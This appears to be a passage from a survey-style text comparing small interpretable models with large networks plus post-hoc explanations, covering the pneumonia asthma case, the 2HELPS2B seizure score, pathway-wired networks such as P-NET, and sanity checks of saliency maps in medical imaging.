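Experiments designed after the models made their predictions support only some of the findings about V4, and none of the other findings. New recordings confirmed which photographs, synthesised images and slight alterations excite or suppress the neurons, and that some neurons respond to dots. The recordings did not test the consolidation step or the dot-detecting circuit, the findings for which the researchers needed a small network.

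Ji-An and colleagues took all eight datasets from published studies and ran no new behavioural experiments. They tested their findings on those data, for example by adding new rules to classical models and checking whether predictions improved. Several patterns also appeared in more than one animal, so they are unlikely to be accidents of a single network. But this does not test whether the networks can be used to predict what an animal will do in a situation nobody has tried. An experiment could test this by, for instance, giving rats a run of rare transitions with rewards and seeing whether they really become indifferent.

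The simplicity of the tasks probably helped a great deal. Ji-An and colleagues say that one would expect to need few variables when an animal only chooses between two options in a single situation. In tasks where people had up to six actions or the rewards varied continuously, the networks that best predicted their choices had 5 to 20 units.

Nobody can draw a network with 20 units as a set of curves. For larger networks, the researchers fit a linear formula that approximates how each preference changes from one trial to the next. This formula is a post-hoc explanation and would miss the kind of curvature they found in the monkey. The formulas they present for people also describe networks with only three or four variables, fewer than the best predictions required.

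The V4 experiment was simple apart from its images. The monkeys looked at a fixed point, each image lasted a tenth of a second, and the models predicted only the average number of spikes in a window of the same length. V4 neurons' responses also change with attention, with recent experience and before eye movements, which Cowley and colleagues leave to later models. A model that covered these effects would need more parts than the 164 filters, though nobody knows how many more.

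## Small and large models compared on medical data

In the 1990s, researchers on a large project built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. They set aside their most accurate models because they worried that hospitals would act on an error nobody had noticed and harm patients.

### Pneumonia and the asthma rule

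*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports the project's results as AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one set of records, neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another set, the gap was about 0.02. The researchers still preferred logistic regression for use with patients.

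Their reason was the pattern that Murdoch and colleagues describe, in which asthma seems to lower a pneumonia patient's risk of death. A rule-based program had found this pattern in the records. It was there because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of asthma patients with pneumonia would die if they were treated at home but only 5 per cent die in intensive care, while 11 per cent of all pneumonia patients die. If nearly all the asthma patients go to intensive care, their recorded death rate will be close to 5 per cent. A model fitted to these records will rate asthma patients as safer than average, and a hospital that followed it would send them home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive. Testing the model on more records would not reveal the mistake, because the asthma patients in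 those records had also received intensive care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, but a network has no single weight that gives the effect of asthma. The asthma input feeds many hidden units, and what each unit does depends on the patient's other features. The researchers knew that someone who suspected a problem with asthma could test for it by switching that input on and off and comparing the outputs, and could then repair the network, for example by retraining it without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed checking. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also get unusually good care and so appear to be at low risk. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

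Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted the additive model of curves and heat maps to one of these sets of records. It has the form

log odds of death = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each fⱼ is a curve for one feature and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair. A term's height adds directly to the log odds. A temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, for instance, which would raise a risk of 10 per cent to about 23. The model has 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and ten for pairs, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs.

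The same paper's second problem is predicting which patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUCs. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
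| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

On these data, people could read the additive model, and it was not noticeably less accurate. The table omits the 1990s neural network, but if that network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia records, the additive model roughly matched it.

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and so did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. An expert can repair such a term by deleting it or redrawing its curve. This may be safer than removing the asthma input and retraining, since a retrained model could pick up the same false pattern from wheezing or another sign of asthma. The curves also revealed a problem with the heart-rate data. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute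 because no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

The abstract of Caruana's AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the 1990s neural network probably also learned false patterns about chest pain and heart disease. The rule-based program, a simpler readable model, had produced no rules about them, so nobody knew about these problems until a richer readable model revealed them.

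The additive model contains far more numbers than a logistic regression, because its curves come from many small trees averaged over 100 rounds of training. People can still read it because each term depends on only one or two inputs, which makes the model decomposable in Lipton's sense. But the readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues list only the ones that contribute most for a particular patient. One patient had a predicted risk of 93 per cent, mainly because of 40 earlier stays in hospital, 19 of them in the past year. Such a list is useful to the patient's doctor, but a false rule like the one about asthma could easily go unnoticed if its term seldom ranks near the top of these lists.

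### A seizure score with six weights

Some medical models are small enough to memorise. Struck and colleagues published a score for the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure during monitoring in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (2017). Many seizures in very ill people cause no visible convulsions and appear only on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The score is called 2HELPS2B, a mnemonic for its six items.

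| Part of the name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz (twice a second) | 1 |
| E | Occasional epilepsy-like discharges | 1 |
| L | One of three listed patterns, such as regular discharges on one side of the brain | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features, such as fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| S | An earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B | Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

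Suppose a patient had a seizure before the recording, and the EEG shows regular discharges on one side of the brain, 2.5 times a second. The patient gets one point for the seizure, one for the pattern and one for its speed. A score of 3 means a risk of 50 per cent. If the recording also shows a brief burst of rhythmic discharges, the score rises to 5 and the risk to 88 per cent. The published risks for scores from 0 to 5 are 5, 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88 per cent, and they follow the formula

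risk = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − score))

so each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

A doctor can work out this score in seconds, see which finding changed the result and notice if somebody has ticked the wrong box. The score is as simulatable as the six-weight network for |x₁ − x₂|, and its inputs have clinical meanings. But five of the six inputs come from a specialist's reading of the EEG. Recognising a brief burst of rhythmic discharges in a noisy recording is probably the hardest part of the task. The score's weight count doesn't include that step, which a network that starts from the raw recording also has to perform.

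### Rudin's argument and its critics

Cynthia Rudin, who helped to develop 2HELPS2B, made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Like Fan and colleagues, she points out that a perfectly accurate explanation would be equivalent to the model, so a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong. If a simple copy agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases, it misdescribes the original in the other 10 per cent, and a doctor cannot tell which group a patient belongs to.

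Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure, she finds that complicated and simple methods often differ little in accuracy, and that researchers who can read a model can use what they see to improve the data and the next version. She also argues, more theoretically, that many different models often fit a dataset with nearly the same accuracy, and that if there are enough of them, people can probably understand at least one. This is plausible for a table of medical records but less clear when the inputs are pixels, and an understandable model may be hard to find even if it exists.

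Her proposal also includes neural networks with millions of weights, designed to classify an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. This design ensures that the comparisons given as reasons for a classification are the ones the network used to make it.

The philosopher Alex John London took nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked, and London argues that medicine should care more about whether careful tests have shown a system to be accurate and reliable than about whether people can explain it. The asthma case is a good reply to part of his argument. The false rule would have passed any test on existing records, and only a trial in which the model affected treatment could have exposed it, by harming patients. But the reply works only if someone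 who knows that asthma is dangerous reads the model. The participants who priced apartments with a visible formula saw the weight for bathrooms and still relied on the formula when it was wrong.

Nguyen, Moreno and colleagues (2023) raise another, practical objection in *MonoNet*. They agree with Rudin that a model interpretable by construction is preferable, but point out that the restrictions can reduce accuracy, and that such a model can grow until nobody can read it. Their example uses data on 81,075 single cells from 20 immune-cell populations, which a model has to tell apart by 13 proteins on the cell surface. A decision tree limited to five comparisons in a row is right 88.85 per cent of the time. An unrestricted tree is right 99.59 per cent of the time, more than ten percentage points better, but needs up to 17 comparisons in a row. A person could still follow the larger tree for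 one cell, but could hardly take in all its branches.

### Small networks on medical images

There is no short score for images, so the comparison is between larger and smaller networks. In *Transfusion*, Raghu and colleagues (2019) trained a family of simple convolutional networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The smallest had about 1 million parameters, compared with about 24 million for ResNet-50, and its AUC was within about 0.01 of ResNet-50's. The small networks did far worse than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so accuracy on everyday photographs is a poor guide to how large a network must be for a medical task.

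Raghu and colleagues also found that training visibly changed the first-layer filters of a small network but had little effect on those of ResNet-50. Pictures of ResNet-50's filters therefore mostly show what was there before it was trained on medical images. This is a better reason to prefer a small network for filter pictures than the smaller number of filters to look at. Still, a network with a million parameters is far too large to read weight by weight.

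MonoNet restricts the form of a network instead of its size. The early layers are ordinary, but from a chosen hidden layer onwards, each unit can only push a given output in one direction. If raising a unit's activation makes the label "B cell" more likely for one cell, it can never make that label less likely for another. MonoNet does this by forcing the later weights to be positive, then giving each unit and each output its own sign.

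The network for the immune-cell data has eight units in its readable layer and about 2,600 parameters in total, going by its stated layer sizes. It is right 90.2 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the five-question tree. But the restriction guarantees only the direction of an effect. To find out what the eight units stand for, Nguyen and colleagues used a post-hoc method, comparing the cells that activated each unit most with those that activated it least.

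They also tested a convolutional MonoNet on six sets of small medical images. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, alongside that of ResNet-18, the smaller of the two ResNets they compared it with.

| Images | ResNet-18 | MonoNet |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 90.7 | 83.6 |
| Breast ultrasound | 86.3 | 81.4 |
| Blood cells | 95.8 | 88.1 |
| Skin lesions | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 85.4 | 81.6 |
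| Abdominal organs | 93.5 | 79.5 |

MonoNet scored about six points lower than the ResNets on average, with almost no loss on skin lesions and a loss of 14 points on organs. Nguyen and colleagues call this an acceptable compromise, but a doctor might not accept about three times as many errors in recognising organs. A stronger competitor than the ResNets, a network produced by Google's automated design service, reached 94.6 per cent on the chest X-rays, 13 points more than MonoNet. The networks differ in design as well as in the restriction that makes part of MonoNet readable, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the loss comes from that restriction.

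On ordinary tables of data, the readable models did about as well as MonoNet. RiskSLIM, the program used to create 2HELPS2B, came last on three of the five tables and first on one. On a table of mammogram findings, its accuracy was only 53.61 per cent, compared with 76.29 per cent for a decision tree. Accuracy this close to chance suggests a problem in how the program was set up, so the result is weak evidence about point scores in general.

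### Parkinson's disease with a thousand parameters

Shabanpour, Kaboodvand and Iravani (2022), in *Parkinson's disease is characterized by sub-second resting-state spatio-oscillatory patterns*, kept their network smaller than most. To study how Parkinson's disease and its medication change the resting EEG, they used data from 25 patients, each recorded once on and once off medication, and 25 healthy people. The network's input was one second of EEG, represented as 50 scalp maps, one for each frequency band. It classified each second as coming from a patient on medication, a patient off medication or a healthy person. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

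The researchers used few parameters because a large network could easily learn the individual quirks of so few people, and because they hoped for clearer maps of what mattered. Of the network's 1,037 parameters, 467 are in three convolutional layers, which have two, three and three filters. The other 570 are in the final layer, which turns the last activations into three scores.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of each version compared. The second dataset came from another laboratory and included 20 patients and 20 healthy people.

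| Parameters | First dataset | Second dataset | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 766 | 54.58 | 58.30 | 56.44 |
| 1,037, without the ReLU | 55.20 | 63.44 | 59.32 |
| 1,037 | 58.46 | 60.63 | 59.54 |
| 1,308 | 61.02 | 57.96 | 59.49 |

Shabanpour and colleagues conclude that more complexity does not necessarily improve accuracy. But the difference between 59.54 and 59.49 is negligible, and the largest version was best on the first dataset and worst on the second. All four versions are also tiny. An earlier network with more than 20,000 parameters separated patients from healthy people with high accuracy, though distinguishing only two groups is an easier task.

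Several details make the result weaker than it looks. The researchers report 58 per cent accuracy on the first dataset, but the accuracies they list for the three groups are 52, 42 and 60 per cent, which average 51. They also seem to have assigned seconds of recording at random to the training and test sets, without keeping each person's recordings together. If so, the network could have scored well on the first dataset partly by recognising people it had already seen. The second dataset should have settled this, but the researchers first retrained the final layer, which holds more than half of the parameters, on that dataset. The second test therefore shows that the filters carried over to new people, but not that the complete network would.

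To learn about the disease, Shabanpour and colleagues used Grad-CAM, the heat-map method that others had applied to pruned image networks, instead of reading the network's 1,037 parameters. They looked for the regions and frequencies that mattered most for each group. For healthy people these were beta waves (12 to 30 hertz) at the back of the head, and for patients off medication they were mainly faster waves over the left motor area. The strength of beta waves at the back of the head was related to patients' motor symptoms (p = 0.032), and beta waves over the motor area were related to how long patients had had the disease (p = 0.039). Neither result is strong, because the researchers tested several such relationships. Any discovery here came from a post-hoc method that works just as well on a network with millions of weights, although a small network may give cleaner maps.

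### Networks wired like biological pathways

Biologists often measure thousands of things in a few hundred people, so a model can easily have more weights than the data can determine. One way to reduce the number of weights is to put a narrow layer between the inputs and the outputs. *Deep in the Bowel* (Le, Quinn and colleagues, 2020) uses such a layer to predict the chemicals in the gut from its bacteria, with samples from 164 people with inflammatory bowel disease and 56 without. A linear model that connects each of 191 bacterial species to each of 1,692 groups of chemicals needs 191 × 1,692 = 323,172 weights. A network with 70 hidden units in between needs 70 × (191 + 1,692) = 131,810. Le and colleagues also removed the connections that seemed least useful before training the network.

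Le and colleagues report that their sparse network predicted better than linear methods. Its hidden units also separated people with the disease from those without it, although the network was trained without diagnoses. But a hidden layer does not always reduce the number of weights. When they grouped the data into 51 kinds of bacteria and 143 classes of chemicals, a full linear model would have needed 7,293 weights and the unpruned network 13,580.

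A more ambitious approach uses existing knowledge to decide which connections may exist. In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built P-NET, a network in which every unit represents a gene or a biological pathway. A pathway is a set of genes and proteins that work together on some process in the cell. Each gene's unit has three inputs, which record whether the gene is mutated, has extra copies or is missing. The unit connects only to the pathways that the gene belongs to, according to the public database Reactome. Small pathways connect to the larger processes that contain them, through five layers.

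P-NET has about 71,000 weights, while a dense network with the same units would have more than 270 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first step, which connects the inputs to the genes. There are about 9,200 genes with three inputs each, so connecting every input to every gene would take some 255 million weights. In P-NET, each gene receives only its own three inputs, so this step has fewer than 28,000 weights.

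Elmarakeby and colleagues trained P-NET on the tumours of 1,013 men to distinguish cancers confined to the prostate from advanced ones that had become resistant to treatment. It reached an AUC of 0.93 and outperformed logistic regression, decision trees and other standard methods. On patients from two other studies, it correctly classified 73 per cent of the early cancers and 80 per cent of the advanced ones. It also had a higher average AUC than a dense network with the same number of weights, but the difference was statistically significant only with 500 or fewer training tumours, where one would expect restricting the connections to help most.

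### Following up one gene

The researchers ranked the genes by importance using DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value under a reference input. They did not read the ranking directly from the model's 71,000 weights, although they describe the model as completely interpretable. The high-ranking genes included several already known to drive prostate cancer, such as AR and TP53, and some less expected ones, such as MDM4.

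They chose MDM4 for further study because it can block the protein made by TP53, which protects against cancer. They followed it up in four ways:

- Extra copies of MDM4 were much more common in resistant tumours than in early ones.
- In an earlier experiment that had raised the activity of some 17,000 genes in prostate cancer cells, high MDM4 activity helped the cells survive a standard drug.
- When the researchers disabled MDM4 in four lines of prostate cancer cells, 50 to 80 per cent fewer cells were alive after 12 days.
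- A drug that blocks MDM4 worked better on cells with a normal TP53 gene than on cells with a mutated one, as one would expect if MDM4 acts through TP53.

This is stronger support than most findings from small networks have, because the experiments did not depend on the model. But the experiments used cells in a dish, and the drug also blocks a related protein, so the finding is far from a treatment. Researchers might also have found the gene without P-NET. The groups differed so much in extra copies of MDM4 that a simple count would have shown it, though the count alone would not have singled out MDM4 from the other genes that differed.

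### Importance scores that come from the wiring

In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (2023), Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET 50 more times, changing only the random starting weights. The new networks predicted about as well as the original, but many importance scores changed. In each of the two highest layers, the unit ranked first in the original network was usually second in the new ones. Another pathway-based network, DTox, was much less stable. The correlation between the scores from two training runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some pairs of runs gave nearly opposite rankings of the units.

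Averaging over many runs removes this kind of variation, but not a bias present in all of them. A unit with many routes leading into it receives more information, and may get a high score for that reason alone. Esser-Skala and Fortelny tested this by shuffling the labels "early" and "advanced" among the tumours, which left nothing real to learn. The networks then predicted at chance level on new tumours, but the scores still differed between units in much the same way from run to run, and they correlated at 0.48 with the scores from the real data.

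The researchers proposed subtracting a unit's score with shuffled labels from its score with real labels. After this correction, the scores for AR and MDM4 stayed clearly above zero, which fits the laboratory results for MDM4, but the score for TP53 fell below zero. TP53's high rank in P-NET was therefore no evidence of its importance, though the gene may still be relevant to prostate cancer.

The correction also made the scores less alike across cancers when the researchers trained P-NET on four different ones. Before the correction, the scores for any two cancers correlated at between 0.55 and 0.83, so much the same pathways would have seemed important in each cancer. Afterwards, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. Such checks were rare among the 25 biology-inspired models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed. Only one had been trained repeatedly, and only one other had been compared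 with shuffled labels.

### Random connections in place of pathways

If these networks work because of their biological wiring, then scrambling it should make them perform worse. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparsity is All You Need* with 15 published models, including P-NET. They replaced the connections taken from pathway databases with random ones, keeping the number of connections per unit the same. For models that use pathways to arrange the input data, they similarly scrambled the arrangement. They ran each version 20 times.

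None of the 15 models did significantly better with real pathways than with random connections. P-NET had an AUC of 0.899 with real pathways and between 0.887 and 0.896 with three kinds of random connections, a difference well within the variation between runs. Three models did significantly better with random connections, though only slightly. One, which predicts whether a cancer will return, scored 0.892 with real pathways and 0.897 with random connections. For five models that ran quickly enough, Caranzano and colleagues repeated the test with 30 sets of random connections and confirmed that the first set had not done well by chance.

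The title overstates what this comparison shows. The choice of connections made no difference to accuracy, but both versions were equally sparse, so the comparison does not show that having few connections was an advantage. The comparison of P-NET with dense networks is better evidence for sparsity. When Caranzano and colleagues varied the share of missing connections from 60 to 99 per cent, the share set by the pathways was never significantly better than the best alternative, and in two models it was worse.

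The consequences are more serious for interpretation than for accuracy. Suppose a unit labelled "cell division" receives input from 30 genes involved in cell division. If it has a high importance score after training, a scientist may conclude that cell division matters in this cancer. But if the network predicts just as well when the unit receives 30 random genes instead, and some of its randomly wired units also get high scores, then good predictions are no evidence that a unit represents the process in its label. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be superposition, with pathway units storing mixtures of unrelated signals. A label given to a unit before training is a hypothesis about what the unit will do, and it still has to be tested.

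Findings about single genes are more reliable, because the inputs are real measurements of those genes however the later layers are wired. Of the 100 features that the cancer-recurrence model ranked highest, 21 were already known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 when the wiring was random. In a model of Alzheimer's disease, the versions with pathway wiring and random wiring both gave significantly higher scores to genes with known links to the disease. The pathways were not needed to find these genes, so P-NET's success with MDM4 does not show that its pathway layers can be interpreted biologically.

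### What kind of data a pathway network needs

In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025), some of whom built P-NET, examined when it works. They compared it with a random forest on the prostate data and scored both by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more of the advanced cancers with fewer false alarms. P-NET scored at least 0.89 and the forest at most 0.86 when they used mutations from the tumours themselves. The forest did better when they used inherited mutations alone. The average patient has less than one harmful inherited mutation among thousands of genes, so almost every input is zero, and P-NET failed to fit even the training data.

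The researchers also created artificial data in which they knew which genes mattered. Some genes were altered more often in one group of patients. Others were altered equally often in both groups, but in one group they tended to vary together. A linear model can find the first kind but would miss the second, which is a reason to use a network. With 1,000 patients, making the genes vary together more strongly generally did not improve P-NET's predictions. With 10,000 patients and no genes of the first kind, the same change raised the score from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.88. Few medical studies have that many patients. Even with 10,000, P-NET tended to give little importance to genes of the second kind when there were strong signals from the first, so a low importance score does not mean that a gene is irrelevant.

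Adding inherited mutations to the tumour data did not improve predictions, but it moved BRCA2, a gene known to contribute to advanced prostate cancer, from 388th to 78th of 4,854. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that extra data can improve what scientists learn from a network even when accuracy stays the same. They also report that BRCA2 ranked first when P-NET used only certain inherited mutations. This result is weaker evidence, because P-NET predicted poorly from those data, and their simulations had shown that rankings mean little when a model performs near chance.

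### Letting the data overrule the database

P-NET's connections are fixed before training, so it cannot use a link that the database lacks. A method called DASH instead uses existing knowledge to help choose which connections to remove during training. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, where one of DASH's developers works, the network first trains for a while with all its connections. DASH then compares them with what biologists already know, removes those that seem unnecessary and continues training, repeating the process until the network is both sparse and accurate. A setting determines how much DASH relies on prior knowledge relative to what the network has learned.

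Suppose that after the first phase one connection has a weight of 0.3 and another a weight of 0.2, and that laboratory experiments support only the second. Ordinary pruning would remove the second because its weight is smaller. DASH may keep it and remove the first. If the first had a weight of 3, DASH could keep it even without support from the literature, and it might point to something new.

The developers used DASH on models of gene regulation, which describe how genes switch each other on and off. They tested it on artificial data, yeast cells and human breast cancer, and report that the pruned networks matched experimental results more closely and predicted better than networks pruned by earlier methods. In breast cancer, the network linked the disease's progress to the signalling pathway of heme, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin, and identified two further genes that might regulate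 it. A drug already exists for one of them. Unlike MDM4, these candidates have not yet been tested in the laboratory.

A network pruned to agree with existing knowledge will look more biological than one pruned by the size of its weights, so its agreement with experiments is evidence only if those experiments did not also guide the pruning. Jonas Fischer, one of the developers, says that the method tolerates imperfect knowledge but can give biased results when the knowledge is badly wrong. Shuffling the prior knowledge before pruning, as Caranzano and colleagues shuffled the pathways, would show how much of the improvement comes from the biology.

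## Tests of explanations added to large medical networks

The main alternative to a small or restricted model is to keep a large one and add a post-hoc explanation. For medical images, this is usually a saliency map. Few research papers on medical image recognition omit one, according to *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023), a philosophical paper about interpretable models in medicine. A saliency map is useful only if it depends on what the network has learned.

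### How two kinds of map are made

For each pixel x, a gradient map gives the gradient of a class's score S, such as the score for pneumonia:

map = ∂S/∂x

If making a pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the map's value at that pixel is 3. A program can compute the value for every pixel by working backwards through the network once, from the output to the image.

Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer. Each filter k in that layer has a grid of activations Aᵏ, with one value for each of Z positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid to get the filter's importance for the class, then adds up the grids in proportion:

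αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = relu(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose there are two filters with average gradients of 0.5 and −0.2. At one position their activations are 4 and 0, so the map's value is 2. At another they are 1 and 3, which gives 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the ReLU sets this to zero. Software then enlarges the grid to cover the whole image.

### Maps from networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a saliency map cannot explain a network if replacing the network's trained weights with random ones leaves the map unchanged. They took several trained networks, including one for ImageNet photographs, and randomised the layers one after another from the output back to the input. After each step they compared the new map with the original.

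In another test they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, we can't learn from the maps how images relate to those labels.

The maps from the gradient method and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so both methods passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass through each ReLU, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. A method that multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's also produced maps that stayed the same.

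The results were less clear for methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values or do something similar. In one example, a bird remained recognisable in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the map had almost immediately stopped matching the original on which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it. Multiplying by the pixel values can preserve a shape whatever the weights are. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is zero and the digit stands out.

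Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. A doctor who sees such a map trace the border of a tumour might conclude that the network had recognised it, even though the map would have traced any sharp border.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes these tests, reporting that their results depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and both gave visibly different maps for an untrained network, so the tests did not favor either method. In ordinary photographs, the object often contains most of the edges, which may be why maps from trained and untrained networks can look so similar. Still, according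 to Grote, other researchers have since replicated Adebayo and colleagues' findings on models for medical diagnosis.

### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

A heat map can depend on a network's weights and still highlight the wrong part of the image. In a 2022 paper, a research team compared seven saliency methods on chest X-rays. The team trained ensembles of 30 networks to recognise ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and turned each heat map into an outline by keeping only its hottest regions. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree.

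Grad-CAM did best overall, but on average it overlapped with the reference outlines 24 per cent less than the three radiologists did. Its hottest pixel fell inside the reference outline 29 per cent less often than the single point a radiologist chose. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76 per cent, and Grad-CAM generally did poorly on small or irregular findings. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' on two findings that affect larger areas of the lung.

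The networks were excellent at recognising support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest pixel on the map lay on the device in only 36 per cent of cases. The researchers could not tell whether the maps were wrong or the networks had relied on something other than the device. The same uncertainty applies to the pruned networks' maps that others scored against outlines of objects.

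The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that the team suspected one cause was technical. The heat maps had only 14 by 14 values, which software stretched over images of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each value covered a square about 143 pixels wide, which is far too coarse to trace a thin tube. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, said saliency maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

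### Explanations that disagree

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same output. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, list this among the known problems, although they defend the use of explanations. It can happen even when every method works as intended. Take an invented score for the risk of a heart attack:

score = 0.02 × age + 0.5 × number of earlier heart attacks

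For a 70-year-old who has had one heart attack, the gradient is 0.02 per year of age and 0.5 per heart attack, so heart attacks seem to matter 25 times as much as age. Multiplying the gradient by the inputs gives 1.4 for age and 0.5 for heart attacks, so age seems to matter more. If we compare the patient with a 65-year-old who has had no heart attacks, age contributes 0.1 and the heart attack 0.5, so the heart attack again seems to matter more.

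Each answer is correct, but for a different question: how much one more year or one more heart attack would add, how the total is made up, and why this patient scores higher than another. Someone who has the formula can work out all three and see why they differ. But when three heat maps from a network with millions of weights conflict, the person reading them cannot tell whether the methods measure different things or one of them is wrong.

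### Maps from very small networks

The maps that failed might not have been more faithful if the networks had been smaller. Adebayo and colleagues tested a network with a single filter of nine weights. The network slides the filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Although the weights were random, several methods, including the plain gradient, produced maps that looked like the output of an edge detector.

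A version with two weights shows how this happens. The image is a row of pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right:

1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3

The network computes relu(w₁ × left pixel + w₂ × right pixel) for every pair of neighbouring pixels and adds up the results. With weights of −2 and 1, only the middle pair (1 and 3) gives a positive total, so only that unit is on. The gradient is −2 and 1 at the two pixels beside the edge, and 0 elsewhere.

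If the signs are reversed, so that the weights are 2 and −1, only the middle pair's unit is off. Ignoring the two ends of the row, the gradient is −1 and 2 at the pixels beside the edge and 1 at the others. The edge stands out in both networks' maps, even though their weights are opposite. The gradients are correct, but a viewer who looked only at where the map changes would learn about the image rather than the network.

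Explanations of small networks have done well in other cases. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reports that every method it compared passed the randomisation test on a simple network with artificial images. But the images were simple too, and the paper did not test a larger network on the same task. For a linear model, the gradient map is the list of weights, so it describes the model completely.

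The causes of these failures suggest that using fewer weights would not have been enough to prevent them. Guided backpropagation discards negative values in a network of any size. Multiplying by the pixels preserves the shape of a digit however few weights the network has, and Grad-CAM's maps are coarse because the last layer has few positions. The pruning experiments described earlier gave mixed results, and maps became less faithful in some networks that had lost many filters. A very small network helps more clearly because a reader can check the map against the weights, as we just did, or do without the map.

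### Newer maps and written explanations

Some newer networks are designed so that their maps come from the computation that produces the output. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents one meant to show how much each patch of an image contributes. When the researchers randomised its weights, as Adebayo and colleagues had done, the new maps had little similarity to the originals. A faithful map must change when the weights are randomised, but a map that does so could still overstate how much some patches contribute.

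*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a less optimistic review from 2026, warns that heat maps often highlight surgical staples, pen marks on the skin or traces left by a particular scanner. The review counts this as a weakness of the maps, but if the network relies on pen marks, a map that highlights them is accurate and the fault is in the network. The review also describes a more worrying case, in which the map matches a doctor's expectations although the network relies on something that merely tends to accompany the disease.

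Medical language models can explain their diagnoses in sentences, which are easier to follow than a heat map. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that explanations, including written ones, may increase clinicians' trust without helping them notice errors. A language model generates both its diagnosis and its explanation by predicting one token after another, and nothing in this process guarantees that the explanation describes how the model reached the diagnosis.

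One way to test a model's written reason is to change the fact it mentions. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia "because of the high fever". If it makes the same diagnosis when the record gives a normal temperature, the fever was not decisive. The fever might still have contributed, since the cough and the X-ray may have been enough without it. A doctor with only a few minutes for a patient is unlikely to run such tests, so they are more practical for the people who build or approve the model.

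### False reassurance

In 2021, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and her colleagues objected to giving doctors explanations of individual predictions. In Cinà and colleagues' summary, users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular case, so they rely on unjustified intuition. Grote similarly writes that saliency maps show doctors "where to look but not what to see". If such a heat map covers the lower left lung and the doctor sees a shadow there, the doctor will probably assume that the network responded to the shadow, when it may have responded to a skin fold or the edge of the image.

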